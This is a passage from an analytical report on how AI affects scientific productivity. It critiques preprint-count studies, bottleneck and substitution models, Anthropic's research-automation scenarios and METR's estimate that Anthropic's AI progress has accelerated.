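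The companies' stake in the results matters little for the message counts, since neither company has an obvious reason to prefer that scientists read papers rather than analyse data. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, however, because the logs are private. The stake matters more for which questions the companies ask and which answers they promote. OpenAI uses the 98 percent figure as a heading on its *Science at the Frontier* summary page. The findings on checking are more credible because they are unflattering. The backlog of hypotheses is less clearly unflattering, because it also suggests that AI is producing good ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

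A comparison group would strengthen this evidence more than independent authors would, and OpenAI's programme created one. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains that the company chose its first participants by lottery after receiving more than 13,000 applications. Winners and losers therefore differ only by chance, and anyone with both lists could compare the projects they finish over the next few years. Some losers will have paid for ChatGPT or used a rival, which would shrink the difference but not bias it in AI's favour. The study instead asked participants to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced the lottery with first come, first served for the next round. The new participants will therefore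 have no such comparison group.

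## Whether scientists who use AI publish more, and what the papers are worth

Publication records avoid some of these problems. They are public, include scientists who ignore surveys, and let researchers compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. But no database records when a scientist starts using AI, so researchers have to infer the date from the papers and can get it wrong.

### Output before and after the first AI-assisted abstract

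In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv, and SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared how often each word occurred in the two versions. They used those frequencies to estimate the share of sentences in each later abstract that AI had modified, and counted an abstract as AI-assisted if that share exceeded 10 percent.

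Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted each author as adopting AI when they posted their first AI-assisted abstract. They then compared the change in that author's monthly output with the change among authors who never posted such an abstract. They left out the core fields of AI, where research was booming anyway. In the supplement, they also use a simpler regression to express the gain in extra papers per year.

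| Repository | Rise in output after adoption | Papers per author in 2022 | Extra papers a year after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 2.38 | 0.83 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 1.65 | 0.66 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 1.83 | 0.55 |

The two ways of estimating the gain do not agree well. On SSRN, 0.55 extra papers on a base of 1.83 is a 30 percent rise, about half the headline figure. Part of the gap may be because the base is an average over all authors in the sample, including those who never adopted AI.

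The gains were largest among authors who probably find writing in English hardest. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed who these authors were from names and affiliations. Output rose by about 89 percent on bioRxiv and SSRN for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by between 24 percent (arXiv) and 46 percent (SSRN). Names are a crude guide to first language, but the pattern resembles the one in the preprint experiment by Wang and colleagues, where AI feedback prompted revisions mainly outside English-speaking countries. It suggests that much of the gain comes from AI making writing easier, which would help scientists publish results but not obtain them.

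Kusumegi and colleagues also used a rough measure of the papers' quality: whether a preprint had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They measured the complexity of the prose by the length of its words and sentences. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in 28,000 referee reports on submissions to a leading machine learning conference, and again when they looked at promotional language instead of complexity.

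This shows that editors and reviewers can rely less on an elaborate, fluent abstract as a sign of careful work, but it does not show that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Anyone can now produce such an abstract in seconds, so reviewers have to judge the substance. That takes longer, and they have more papers to judge.

### How the dating rule can create a false gain

A researcher who never uses AI might post four papers a year at random times. If a useless detector flags one in four at random, the researcher averages three unflagged papers and one flagged paper a year. Only unflagged papers count before the first flag, so the measured rate is three a year. Both kinds count afterward, so the rate is four. If a study dates adoption from the first flagged paper, output seems to rise by a third at that point, although the researcher's work hasn't changed.

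More generally, if the detector flags a share $p$ of papers, the apparent gain is a factor of $1/(1-p)$. This is the central point of *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026). Even a perfect detector would not solve the problem, because the error comes from dating a scientist's adoption of AI by their first flagged paper. The adoption month also tends to have unusually many papers, since a month with five papers is more likely to contain a flagged one than a month with one. Kusumegi and colleagues left that month out of their chart for this reason, and it showed a sharp spike when Renault and colleagues put it back.

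They then simulated 100,000 authors whose average output never changed. When they dated adoption by the first flag, the standard test showed a significant gain 99.8 percent of the time. When they assigned dates at random, it showed one 4.9 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Finally, they rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the AI detector with triggers that could not reveal AI use. The last column converts the original method's estimates from logarithms.

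| What counts as adoption | Average estimate | Equivalent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| First abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
| First abstract flagged at random | 0.30 | 35% |
| First abstract flagged by the AI detector, before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 | 12% |

Using the word "data" in an abstract presumably does not raise a scientist's output. Renault and colleagues conclude that a rise of this shape is not evidence that AI raises output, though they do not claim that AI has no effect. They tested only arXiv, but the same dating rule produced the larger figures for bioRxiv and SSRN. Their comment has since appeared in *PNAS*, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

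### How much of the gain survives

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the error exists but dispute its size. They note that prolific authors receive more flags of any kind, so genuine AI users appear among the randomly flagged authors 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as expected by chance. If AI really raises output, the randomly flagged authors will show some of that increase too, which will make the error look larger than it is.

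Their stronger objection is that the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged, so a fair test has to flag at random exactly as many papers as the AI detector does, which is 14.7 percent. When Kusumegi and colleagues ran that test, the detector's estimate exceeded the random one by 0.119, or about 13 percent more output. The estimate in the replication was 0.36, so roughly two thirds of the original gain could be an artefact of the dating rule and one third is not.

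They also tried designs that avoid the problem altogether. In one, they took authors with AI-assisted abstracts in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2022 with the first half of 2024. Output rose 17 percent, or 25 percent for authors with the clearest signs of AI use. The same comparison in the years before ChatGPT showed no rise. In another, they compared new adopters with authors who had posted the same number of papers that month but had not yet adopted AI. The gain was about 7 percent, which they regard as a lower bound because many of the comparison authors soon adopted AI themselves. In a third set of estimates, which used no adoption date, authors posted more papers in the quarter after they had used more AI.

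The reply therefore answers the specific charge. Some association between AI use and output remains, but it looks more like 7 to 25 percent than the 36 percent first reported for arXiv. The association may not be causal, and Kusumegi and colleagues say explicitly that they claim neither a causal effect nor a particular size. A scientist with three half-finished drafts, for example, has a good reason to try ChatGPT but would soon have posted more papers without it. The 17 percent estimate has no comparison group, so it includes anything else that raised these scientists' output between 2022 and 2024.

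### Forty years of AI methods

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a much larger multiple in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in January 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations.

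In most of these papers, "AI" means machine learning used as a research method, not a chatbot. A biologist who asks ChatGPT to tidy an abstract would usually count as a non-user. The data start in 1980, and the methods Hao and colleagues found most often include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that analyse images. Only about 12 percent of the papers date from 2023 or later. The results for those years point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

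The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. To account for this, Hao and colleagues matched 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.6 percent more papers and received 24 percent more citations. Most of the threefold difference therefore disappears when scientists with similar early records are compared. Even the remaining 9.6 percent may reflect something the matching missed, such as better funding or a move to a larger laboratory.

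Part of the threefold figure may also have the same cause as the false gain on arXiv. Hao and colleagues count scientists as AI users if they have published an AI paper, and such papers make up 0.75 percent of the total. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with twenty papers would be nearly twenty times as likely to have one as a scientist with a single paper. Prolific scientists would then be overrepresented among AI users even if AI did nothing for their output.

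### Whether topics are narrowing

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. A language model turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline, found the centre of the cloud, and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

$$KE = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

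Here $p_i$ is the position of paper $i$ and $c$ is the centre. Hao and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers without AI. The median distance was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another. They interpret this as many researchers working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results.

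They suggest that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Topics have more AI papers when their papers mention data more often, and this link has grown stronger over time. But papers that use machine learning naturally mention data, so the measure is partly circular. The language model may also place papers closer together because they share a method, even when their subjects differ.

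The 4.63 percent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that any science has shrunk by that amount. That would require AI work to displace work on other topics. Citation patterns point in the opposite direction, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors cited more books, more recent papers and slightly less famous ones after adopting AI. Scientists who read more widely may still choose safer projects, which nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encourages.

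*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whole fields, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Most of the trends it measured did not change direction or speed after 2022. Many of its measures concern how scientists write, such as vocabulary, section headings and the number of tables, and would reveal little about discovery even if they had changed. Topic diversity and the number of papers are more relevant.

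Bekkerman and colleagues measured topic diversity by drawing random pairs of papers and calculating how little their scientific terms overlapped. Diversity stayed almost flat in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell throughout the decade, if anything more slowly after 2022. In health and life sciences it seemed to drop after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences, data availability and ethics approval, which journals increasingly require. The remaining decline in health sciences depends on the figure for 2025. With only three years of data after 2022, the study could have missed a modest acceleration in the decline of diversity.

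Narrowing also isn't necessarily bad for discovery. Computer scientists converged on deep learning during a decade when it advanced very quickly. Narrowing hurts a field when researchers crowd onto a poor problem or neglect a better one, but neither measure of diversity can distinguish that from a useful concentration of effort.

The trend in the number of papers did change in some fields, which doesn't quite fit the paper's title. Bekkerman and colleagues estimated a trend for each region, and the table adds up the regions.

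| Field | Extra papers each year, 2015–2022 | Extra papers each year after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 4,300 | 13,100 |
| Physics | 800 | 3,100 |
| Mathematics | 170 | 1,200 |
| Life sciences | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| Health sciences | 8,800 | 8,000 |

The acceleration is clearest in computer science and in papers from Asia. Both patterns would fit a technology that makes it easier to write in English. But a growing share of computer science is research about AI, which attracted many new researchers in these years. In mathematics, the change is statistically significant only in Asia. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the jump in the life sciences mostly to recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic.

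### Why faster researchers might refine each paper less

If AI makes researchers faster, they could spend the saved time improving each paper or starting the next one. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models this choice with mathematics that ecologists use for foraging animals. An animal should leave a berry patch when the next berry would take longer to find there than elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher should stop improving a paper when another week on it would yield less than a week spent on new projects.

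In the model, a researcher first spends a fixed time finding out what a project is worth, then either drops it or develops it. Development begins with the work needed to publish at all, such as figures and formatting. After that, the researcher can refine the paper with further experiments or analysis, each adding less than the last. If $v$ is the most the project could be worth and $u(t)$ is the fraction realised after $t$ weeks of development, the researcher should stop when

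$$v\,u'(t) = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the average return on a week of work across all projects. The left-hand side is what another week on this paper would add. When AI shortens the search for good projects or the required work, $\lambda$ rises, and the researcher stops sooner. AI that speeds up refinement itself has the opposite effect on thoroughness, because each week of refinement then achieves more.

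To illustrate how large the effects could be, suppose all projects are equally valuable, the search and the required work together take four months, and each month of refinement captures 63 percent of the value still unrealised. The best strategy in each case is then as follows.

| What AI speeds up | Papers a year | Share of each project's value realised | Total value a year, compared with no AI |
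|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 86% | 1.00x |
| Search and required work, twofold | 3.4 | 78% | 1.54x |
| Refinement only, twofold | 2.3 | 91% | 1.21x |
| Everything, twofold | 4.0 | 86% | 2.00x |

In the second row, the number of papers rises by 69 percent and their total value by 54 percent, so a count of papers overstates the gain. In the third row, the count understates it. Duede and colleagues emphasise the first case, warning that researchers will do more work less well. That would happen only if AI speeds up search and required work more than it speeds up refinement. Help with writing could count as either required work or refinement, since they class proofreading as the former and polishing prose as the latter.

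The model also predicts that researchers will become choosier about which projects they publish if AI makes promising ones quicker to find. If AI instead makes papers quicker to produce, they will publish weaker results that they would once have abandoned. Duede and colleagues assume an AI that makes no mistakes and costs almost nothing, so errors would come on top of these effects. The model is not based on data, and it defines value as whatever rewards the researcher. A paper with fewer checks may therefore count as valuable because it benefits its author, even if it harms a colleague who later relies on it.

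### What a count of papers can show

Scientists who post more papers may be completing more research, but they may also be splitting the same results across more papers or adding their names to more of their colleagues' work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested the last possibility by crediting each of $n$ authors with $1/n$ of a paper, and the gain remained. Adjustments like this can't measure how much new knowledge a paper contains. Citations help a little, but they also depend on how fashionable a topic is, and AI has been a fashionable topic.

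The most important ambiguity for the pace of discovery is whether the extra papers report new results or old ones. A scientist with a backlog of unpublished findings could publish a burst of papers after adopting ChatGPT, then fall back to the rate at which experiments produce new findings. The data of Kusumegi and colleagues end 18 months after ChatGPT's release, too early to distinguish such a burst from a lasting increase in the publication rate, let alone from a rate that keeps rising.

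If the 7 to 25 percent increase in papers is real and lasts, it is about the same as the 11 to 18 percent increase in output implied by the hours that scientists say they save. It is also evidence against any claim that the models of 2023 and early 2024 made whole projects several times faster. With that large a speedup, scientists would presumably have published far more, unless they put nearly all of the gain into better papers. The counts are much weaker evidence about the AI agents of 2026, since even the longest series stops in 2025.

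## How time saved on some tasks becomes output for a whole project

Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that AI nearly halves the time their tasks take, but based on preprint counts, AI users appear to post only 7 to 25 percent more papers. The figures come from different years and tools, but a gap like this would exist even if they didn't, because every project includes work that AI does not speed up.

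### The bottleneck formula

Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of a project's hours go $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone. If the project used to take 100 hours, the untouched part still takes $100(1-s)$ hours and the other part now takes $100s/k$. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speedup of the whole project:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

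A reasonable value of $s$ for research today is 0.38. This is Anthropic's median estimate, across fields, of the share of a project's researcher hours that current AI could take over, according to *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In a laboratory science where physical work takes up 40 percent of the hours, $s$ cannot exceed 0.6 unless robots do that work.

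| Speedup on the tasks AI helps with | Whole project, if AI helps with 38% of hours | Whole project, if AI helps with 60% of hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.23x | 1.43x |
| 5x | 1.44x | 1.92x |
| 10x | 1.52x | 2.17x |
| 100x | 1.60x | 2.46x |
| No limit | 1.61x | 2.50x |

Raising AI's speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold on the same 38 percent of the work makes the project only 5 percent faster. Extending the tenfold speedup from 38 to 60 percent of the work instead makes the project 43 percent faster. Once AI is quick at a task, most of the remaining gain comes from tasks it does not yet do.

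The formula can overestimate the time saved because it adds up tasks as if they were done one after another. A biologist often analyses one batch of samples while the next is growing, and in that case faster analysis doesn't make the project finish sooner. The formula can also underestimate the time saved because it assumes that a project needs the same number of experiments however fast the analysis becomes. A chemist who can quickly predict which compounds will work may need to make and test only ten instead of fifty.

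### Weak links and substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily one kind of work, such as analysis, can replace another, such as bench work. If analysis becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to bench work, a laboratory uses about $\sigma$ percent more analysis for each hour at the bench. At $\sigma = 0$, the ratio of analysis to bench work stays fixed.

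Let $k$ now be how many times cheaper AI makes its share of the work. A laboratory that keeps its budget constant and chooses the best mix of tasks can then raise its output by a factor of

$$G = \left[(1-s) + s\,k^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

$G$ is an average of the gains on the individual tasks, weighted by their original share of the hours. At $\sigma = 0$ it is the harmonic mean, which is the bottleneck formula again. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, $k^s$, and at $\sigma = 2$ it is the arithmetic mean. The lower the elasticity, the more the tasks with the smallest gains pull the average down.

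The table uses $k = 16$, which is roughly the cost advantage that Anthropic assumes.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | AI does 38% of the work, 16 times cheaper | AI does 60% of the work, 16 times cheaper | AI does 60% of the work for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6x | 2.3x | 2.5x |
| 0.25 | 1.7x | 2.7x | 3.4x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 3.3x | 6.3x |
| 0.75 | 2.3x | 4.2x | 39x |
| 1 | 2.9x | 5.3x | No limit |

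If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that AI cannot do, which Charles Jones describes as weak links, limit output even when AI costs nothing. If computing had made up 5 percent of the cost of producing everything else, and the elasticity were 0.5, the 100-million-fold gain in transistors that Jones cites would have raised total output by only 11 percent. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, applied the same reasoning to AI at a September 2026 discussion. 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, reports Furman's view that parts of the economy that are not yet automated could keep growth from exploding.

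The weak link also takes up a growing share of the budget. In the laboratory with $\sigma = 0.5$, bench work rises from 40 to 73 percent of spending once AI does everything else at a sixteenth of the cost. The next improvement in AI therefore affects only the other 27 percent.

Getting from 40 to 73 percent requires moving people and money to the bench. If the laboratory cannot add bench hours, because it lacks space or trained staff, the gain at $\sigma = 0.5$ falls from 3.3x to 2.3x. At $\sigma = 0$ there would be no gain, since the analysts would finish early and wait for data. Scientists reported a backlog of untested hypotheses to Codreanu and colleagues, as one would expect where effort is slow to move.

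So the answer depends heavily on $\sigma$, which is hard to determine for research. It presumably varies by field. It may also shrink as AI gets cheaper, because a laboratory can drop its least informative experiments first but must still run the one that confirms the result.

### Where researchers use Claude, and where they don't

Anthropic's study of research sessions, published on 5 November 2026, combines a model of this kind with data on what scientists do. Its lead authors are Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff. (Ben Jones is a different person from Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links.) They analysed 128,914 sessions with Claude's general interface and 78,135 with Claude Code, the company's coding tool, all from personal subscriptions in August and September 2026. They also surveyed 528 researchers.

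To compare sessions with the working day, they used *SciNet*, a database of research tasks that Althoff and Cristian Alamos built with language models. The version in the study divides research into 7,262 tasks across 34 fields, with an estimate of the hours each takes. A language model then assigned every session to one task. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, gives the main results.

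| Type of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products. In the survey, researchers ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important work for discovery, followed by data gathering. In the table, these are the two types of work whose share of AI use falls furthest below their share of researchers' hours. If AI did everything else instantly but didn't speed up these two, the whole project would be at most 2.8x faster under the bottleneck formula.

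Use for data gathering was low for clinical and biochemical data, which somebody has to collect in person, but could be high for data that researchers collect online. The shortfall in ideas may also depend on the product. In Claude Science, a specialised version, ideas and hypotheses made up 8 percent of sessions, according to 新智元, about the same as their share of research time. This difference may arise because researchers who seek out a specialised tool have different work to do.

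Claude use varies by field, as it does by task. Computer scientists are 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for 32.7 percent of the Claude Code sessions. Chemists and medical researchers account for a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers.

Anthropic tried to explain the pattern by scoring each task on how well AI could do it in principle. A language model compared pairs of research steps and picked the one better suited to AI, and these comparisons produced a ranking like the one used for chess players. Researchers used Claude for the top fifth of tasks about twice as much as expected from the hours spent on them, and Claude Code about four times as much. They hardly used either for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures and most other physical work.

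The scores correlate at 0.78 with how well a task suits reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This could plausibly explain why AI is better at statistical tests than at historical interpretation. But the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because much of the data for both measures came from language models.

The software also sorts sessions imprecisely. On 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels, it chose the right field 83 percent of the time but the right task only 69 percent of the time. It did worse, at 64 percent, on transcripts that did not contain the label's wording. Broad categories such as data analysis are more reliable, since many errors presumably confuse similar tasks, and 박 reports that using only the confident classifications barely changed the correlations. But session counts, like message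 counts, do not measure hours.

### Three scenarios

Anthropic then asked how much more research the same budget could produce. It presents the results as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts, and none of them measures a gain that has already happened.

The first scenario assumes that every researcher uses current AI as fully as its abilities allow. The survey described five levels of AI involvement, from none to complete automation, and Anthropic took these to mean that AI takes over 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the human hours on a task. Anthropic assigned each task a level based on the capability score. AI would then take over 27 to 52 percent of a project's hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38 percent.

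新智元 converts the 38 percent into nearly two days of a five-day week, which would be right only for someone who did nothing but research. SciNet estimates that teaching, refereeing and other duties take 63.4 percent of researchers' time, so AI would take over 38 percent of the rest, which is about 14 percent of the week, or 0.7 days. In a 45-hour week this is 6.3 hours, close to the 6.9 hours that scientists told Codreanu and colleagues they save. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the first figure assumes full use of AI and the second relies on scientists' memory.

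In the second scenario, AI does most of the non-physical work, and in the third it does all of it. The table combines figures from 新智元 and from Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

| Field | Current AI, fully adopted | AI does most non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02x | about 7x | 15–16x |
| Computer science | 1.96x | nearly 8x | 15–16x |
| Chemistry | 1.41x | 2–3x | 3–4x |

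The arts have the lowest gain with current AI, at 1.35x, but reach 15 to 16x in the last column, as statistics does. Their current gain is low because AI cannot yet do the interpretive work well, and the last scenario assumes that it can. Chemistry gains slightly more than the arts with current AI but far less in the last scenario, because its physical work remains.

The elasticity matters little in the first scenario because AI does part of many tasks, leaving fewer of them entirely slow. If AI took over the same fraction of every task, the gain would be 1.34x at 27 percent of hours and 1.95x at 52 percent, whatever the elasticity. These gains are close to the published figures for the arts and statistics. The main uncertainty in this scenario is therefore whether AI can take over the hours that Anthropic assigns to it.

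新智元 loosely describes the middle scenario as giving AI 75 percent of the non-physical work. If AI did three quarters of the hours on each such task, output could rise at most 3.4-fold, far below the figure for computer science. The numbers make more sense if AI does three quarters of these tasks completely and part of the remainder. At an elasticity of 0.5, output in a field without physical work then rises six- to sevenfold if AI does between a quarter and half of the remaining tasks. Removing the last quarter of human involvement therefore adds more to output than removing all the rest.

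### Why the figures stop at sixteen and four

The 16x figure is a ratio of costs. Anthropic assumes that an AI agent costs \$30 an hour and a researcher \$95, and that the agent needs 0.2 hours for what takes a person one hour. AI therefore does an hour's worth of a researcher's work for \$6, and 95 divided by 6 is 15.8. When AI does all the work, $s = 1$ and the formula reduces to $G = k$, whatever the elasticity, so the top figure is simply the assumed cost ratio. Halving the price of AI would double the gain to about 32x, and raising it tenfold would cut the gain to 1.6x.

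The agent in this scenario is five times as fast as a person, so one agent working step by step would finish a fully digital project in a fifth of the time. The rest of the sixteenfold increase in output, a factor of about three, comes from running more projects side by side for the same money. In a line of research where each project depends on the last, only the fivefold speedup would make results arrive sooner. More agents could shorten a project further if its steps can run in parallel.

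If a researcher spent just three minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, the largest gain would drop from 15.8x to 8.8x. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe this problem at the company, where by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every employee hour and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week.

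The laboratory figure of three to four times is instead higher than the 2.5x that the bottleneck formula allows. The difference arises because a laboratory can do more planning and analysis to reduce the experiments it needs. Take a result that used to need 40 hours at the bench and 60 hours of other work. If AI does the other work at a sixteenth of the human cost and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the cheapest way to get an equally valuable result uses 22 hours at the bench and 132 hours' worth of planning and analysis. Those 132 hours cost as much as about 8 human hours, so the total cost falls from the equivalent of 100 human hours to 30, and the same budget yields 3.3 times as many results.

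With physical work at 40 percent, the published range of 3x to 4x corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7. An elasticity of 0.5 also fits the other two scenarios reasonably well. The elasticity could be lower in fields where theory predicts experiments badly, and at zero the laboratory gain would be 2.3x. It might be near 1 where simulation is already reliable, which would give more than 5x.

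### Costs and delays outside the model

To produce 3.3 times as many results at 22 bench hours each, a laboratory needs 73 bench hours, up from 40. It also needs more reagents, animals and instrument time. Radar Digital notes that the model does not fully count spending on equipment and materials, which rises with the number of experiments rather than the amount of thinking. In a field where an instrument costs more than the people who use it, the 40 percent of a researcher's hours spent on physical work understates the bottleneck.

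Counting hours of work also leaves out time spent waiting. A study of ageing in mice might take up little of a researcher's week and still last two years, and a new drug must go through clinical trials. Extra analysis can't shorten the study or the trials unless it makes them unnecessary. Under the constant-budget model, a laboratory's output can rise a lot while its individual projects finish hardly any sooner, because the laboratory runs more of them at once.

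According to Radar Digital, the model does not fully account for the quality of hypotheses either. If AI generates more ideas but a smaller share of them are right, part of the extra bench time goes into testing wrong ones. Better hypotheses would reduce that waste and could make the scenarios too pessimistic. Amodei's case for a compressed century depends largely on AI improving hypotheses, which a count of tasks done per dollar would not measure.

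It may be a long time before AI does all non-physical work. Some 40 percent of the surveyed researchers expect AI to carry out whole projects by 2030 and 64 percent by 2035, while 16 percent expect it never will. Most of those surveyed work in the life and health sciences and already know AI well. Claude Science worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3 percent of its biology and biomedical sessions, but a session covers only part of a project, equivalent on average to 10.3 hours of human work, according to 新智元.

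Each scenario describes a one-time change, so the equation MacAskill and Moorhouse use can convert it into years of progress. If research effort in every field rose 16-fold overnight and then grew at its old rate, the first decade would produce about 44 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Annual growth in knowledge would fall from 10 percent to 3.6 percent over that decade. A 3.3-fold rise would produce about 21 years' worth, and the doubling that Anthropic attributes to current AI in statistics would produce 15.

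This would change if the price of AI kept falling. If it halved every year, effective effort in a fully automated digital field would double every year, about the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade requires. In a laboratory science with an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall in price would bring smaller gains each year, and output could not exceed 6.25 times its old level while people still did the bench work.

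## AI research as the field where an acceleration has been measured

Anthropic's scenarios describe gains that AI could bring to each science, but in AI research, outside evaluators have tried to measure a gain that has already happened. METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. The assessment estimates a field's rate of progress, which neither the trials nor the counts of papers could do.

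Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, staffing data, employee surveys and figures on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's AI.

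*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most members of the team thought Anthropic was probably progressing twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

No single test can track AI for several years, because models eventually score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale, as the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In the standard form of the theory, the expected score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

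$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (C_i - D_j)}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the model's capability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_j$ describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can estimate a model's capability without results from every benchmark. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones, according to a companion page, *Epoch AI*.

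The rate of progress is the slope of these scores over time. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots METR's graph and puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

But the scale has no natural unit. The scores show which of two models is better, but the distance between them depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Recent progress looks faster if the hardest tasks are assumed to lie far apart in difficulty, and much of the acceleration disappears if they are assumed to lie close together. Depending on the assumption, the new rate of progress is anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

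| Analysis | New rate compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Alternative methods | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | about 2x |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. METR gives two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

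### A jump or a steeper trend

A year of fast progress could be a one-time gain from one unusually good model. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new line of Anthropic models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's report, cites leaked information that the line is larger than the Opus models and suggests that extra compute may have produced part of the jump. If so, progress could later slow again.

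Results from unreleased models make it less likely that the acceleration was only a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump hard to defend. However, in dprkay's replotting, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before still fits the data well.

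In December, after METR had left, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Progress therefore had not stalled, though one more model is not enough to determine how fast it is.

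### More compute or better methods

AI companies have always improved their models partly by training them with more compute, so steady growth in compute was already part of the old trend. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster than before. METR saw the company's figures and is confident that compute growth did not speed up.

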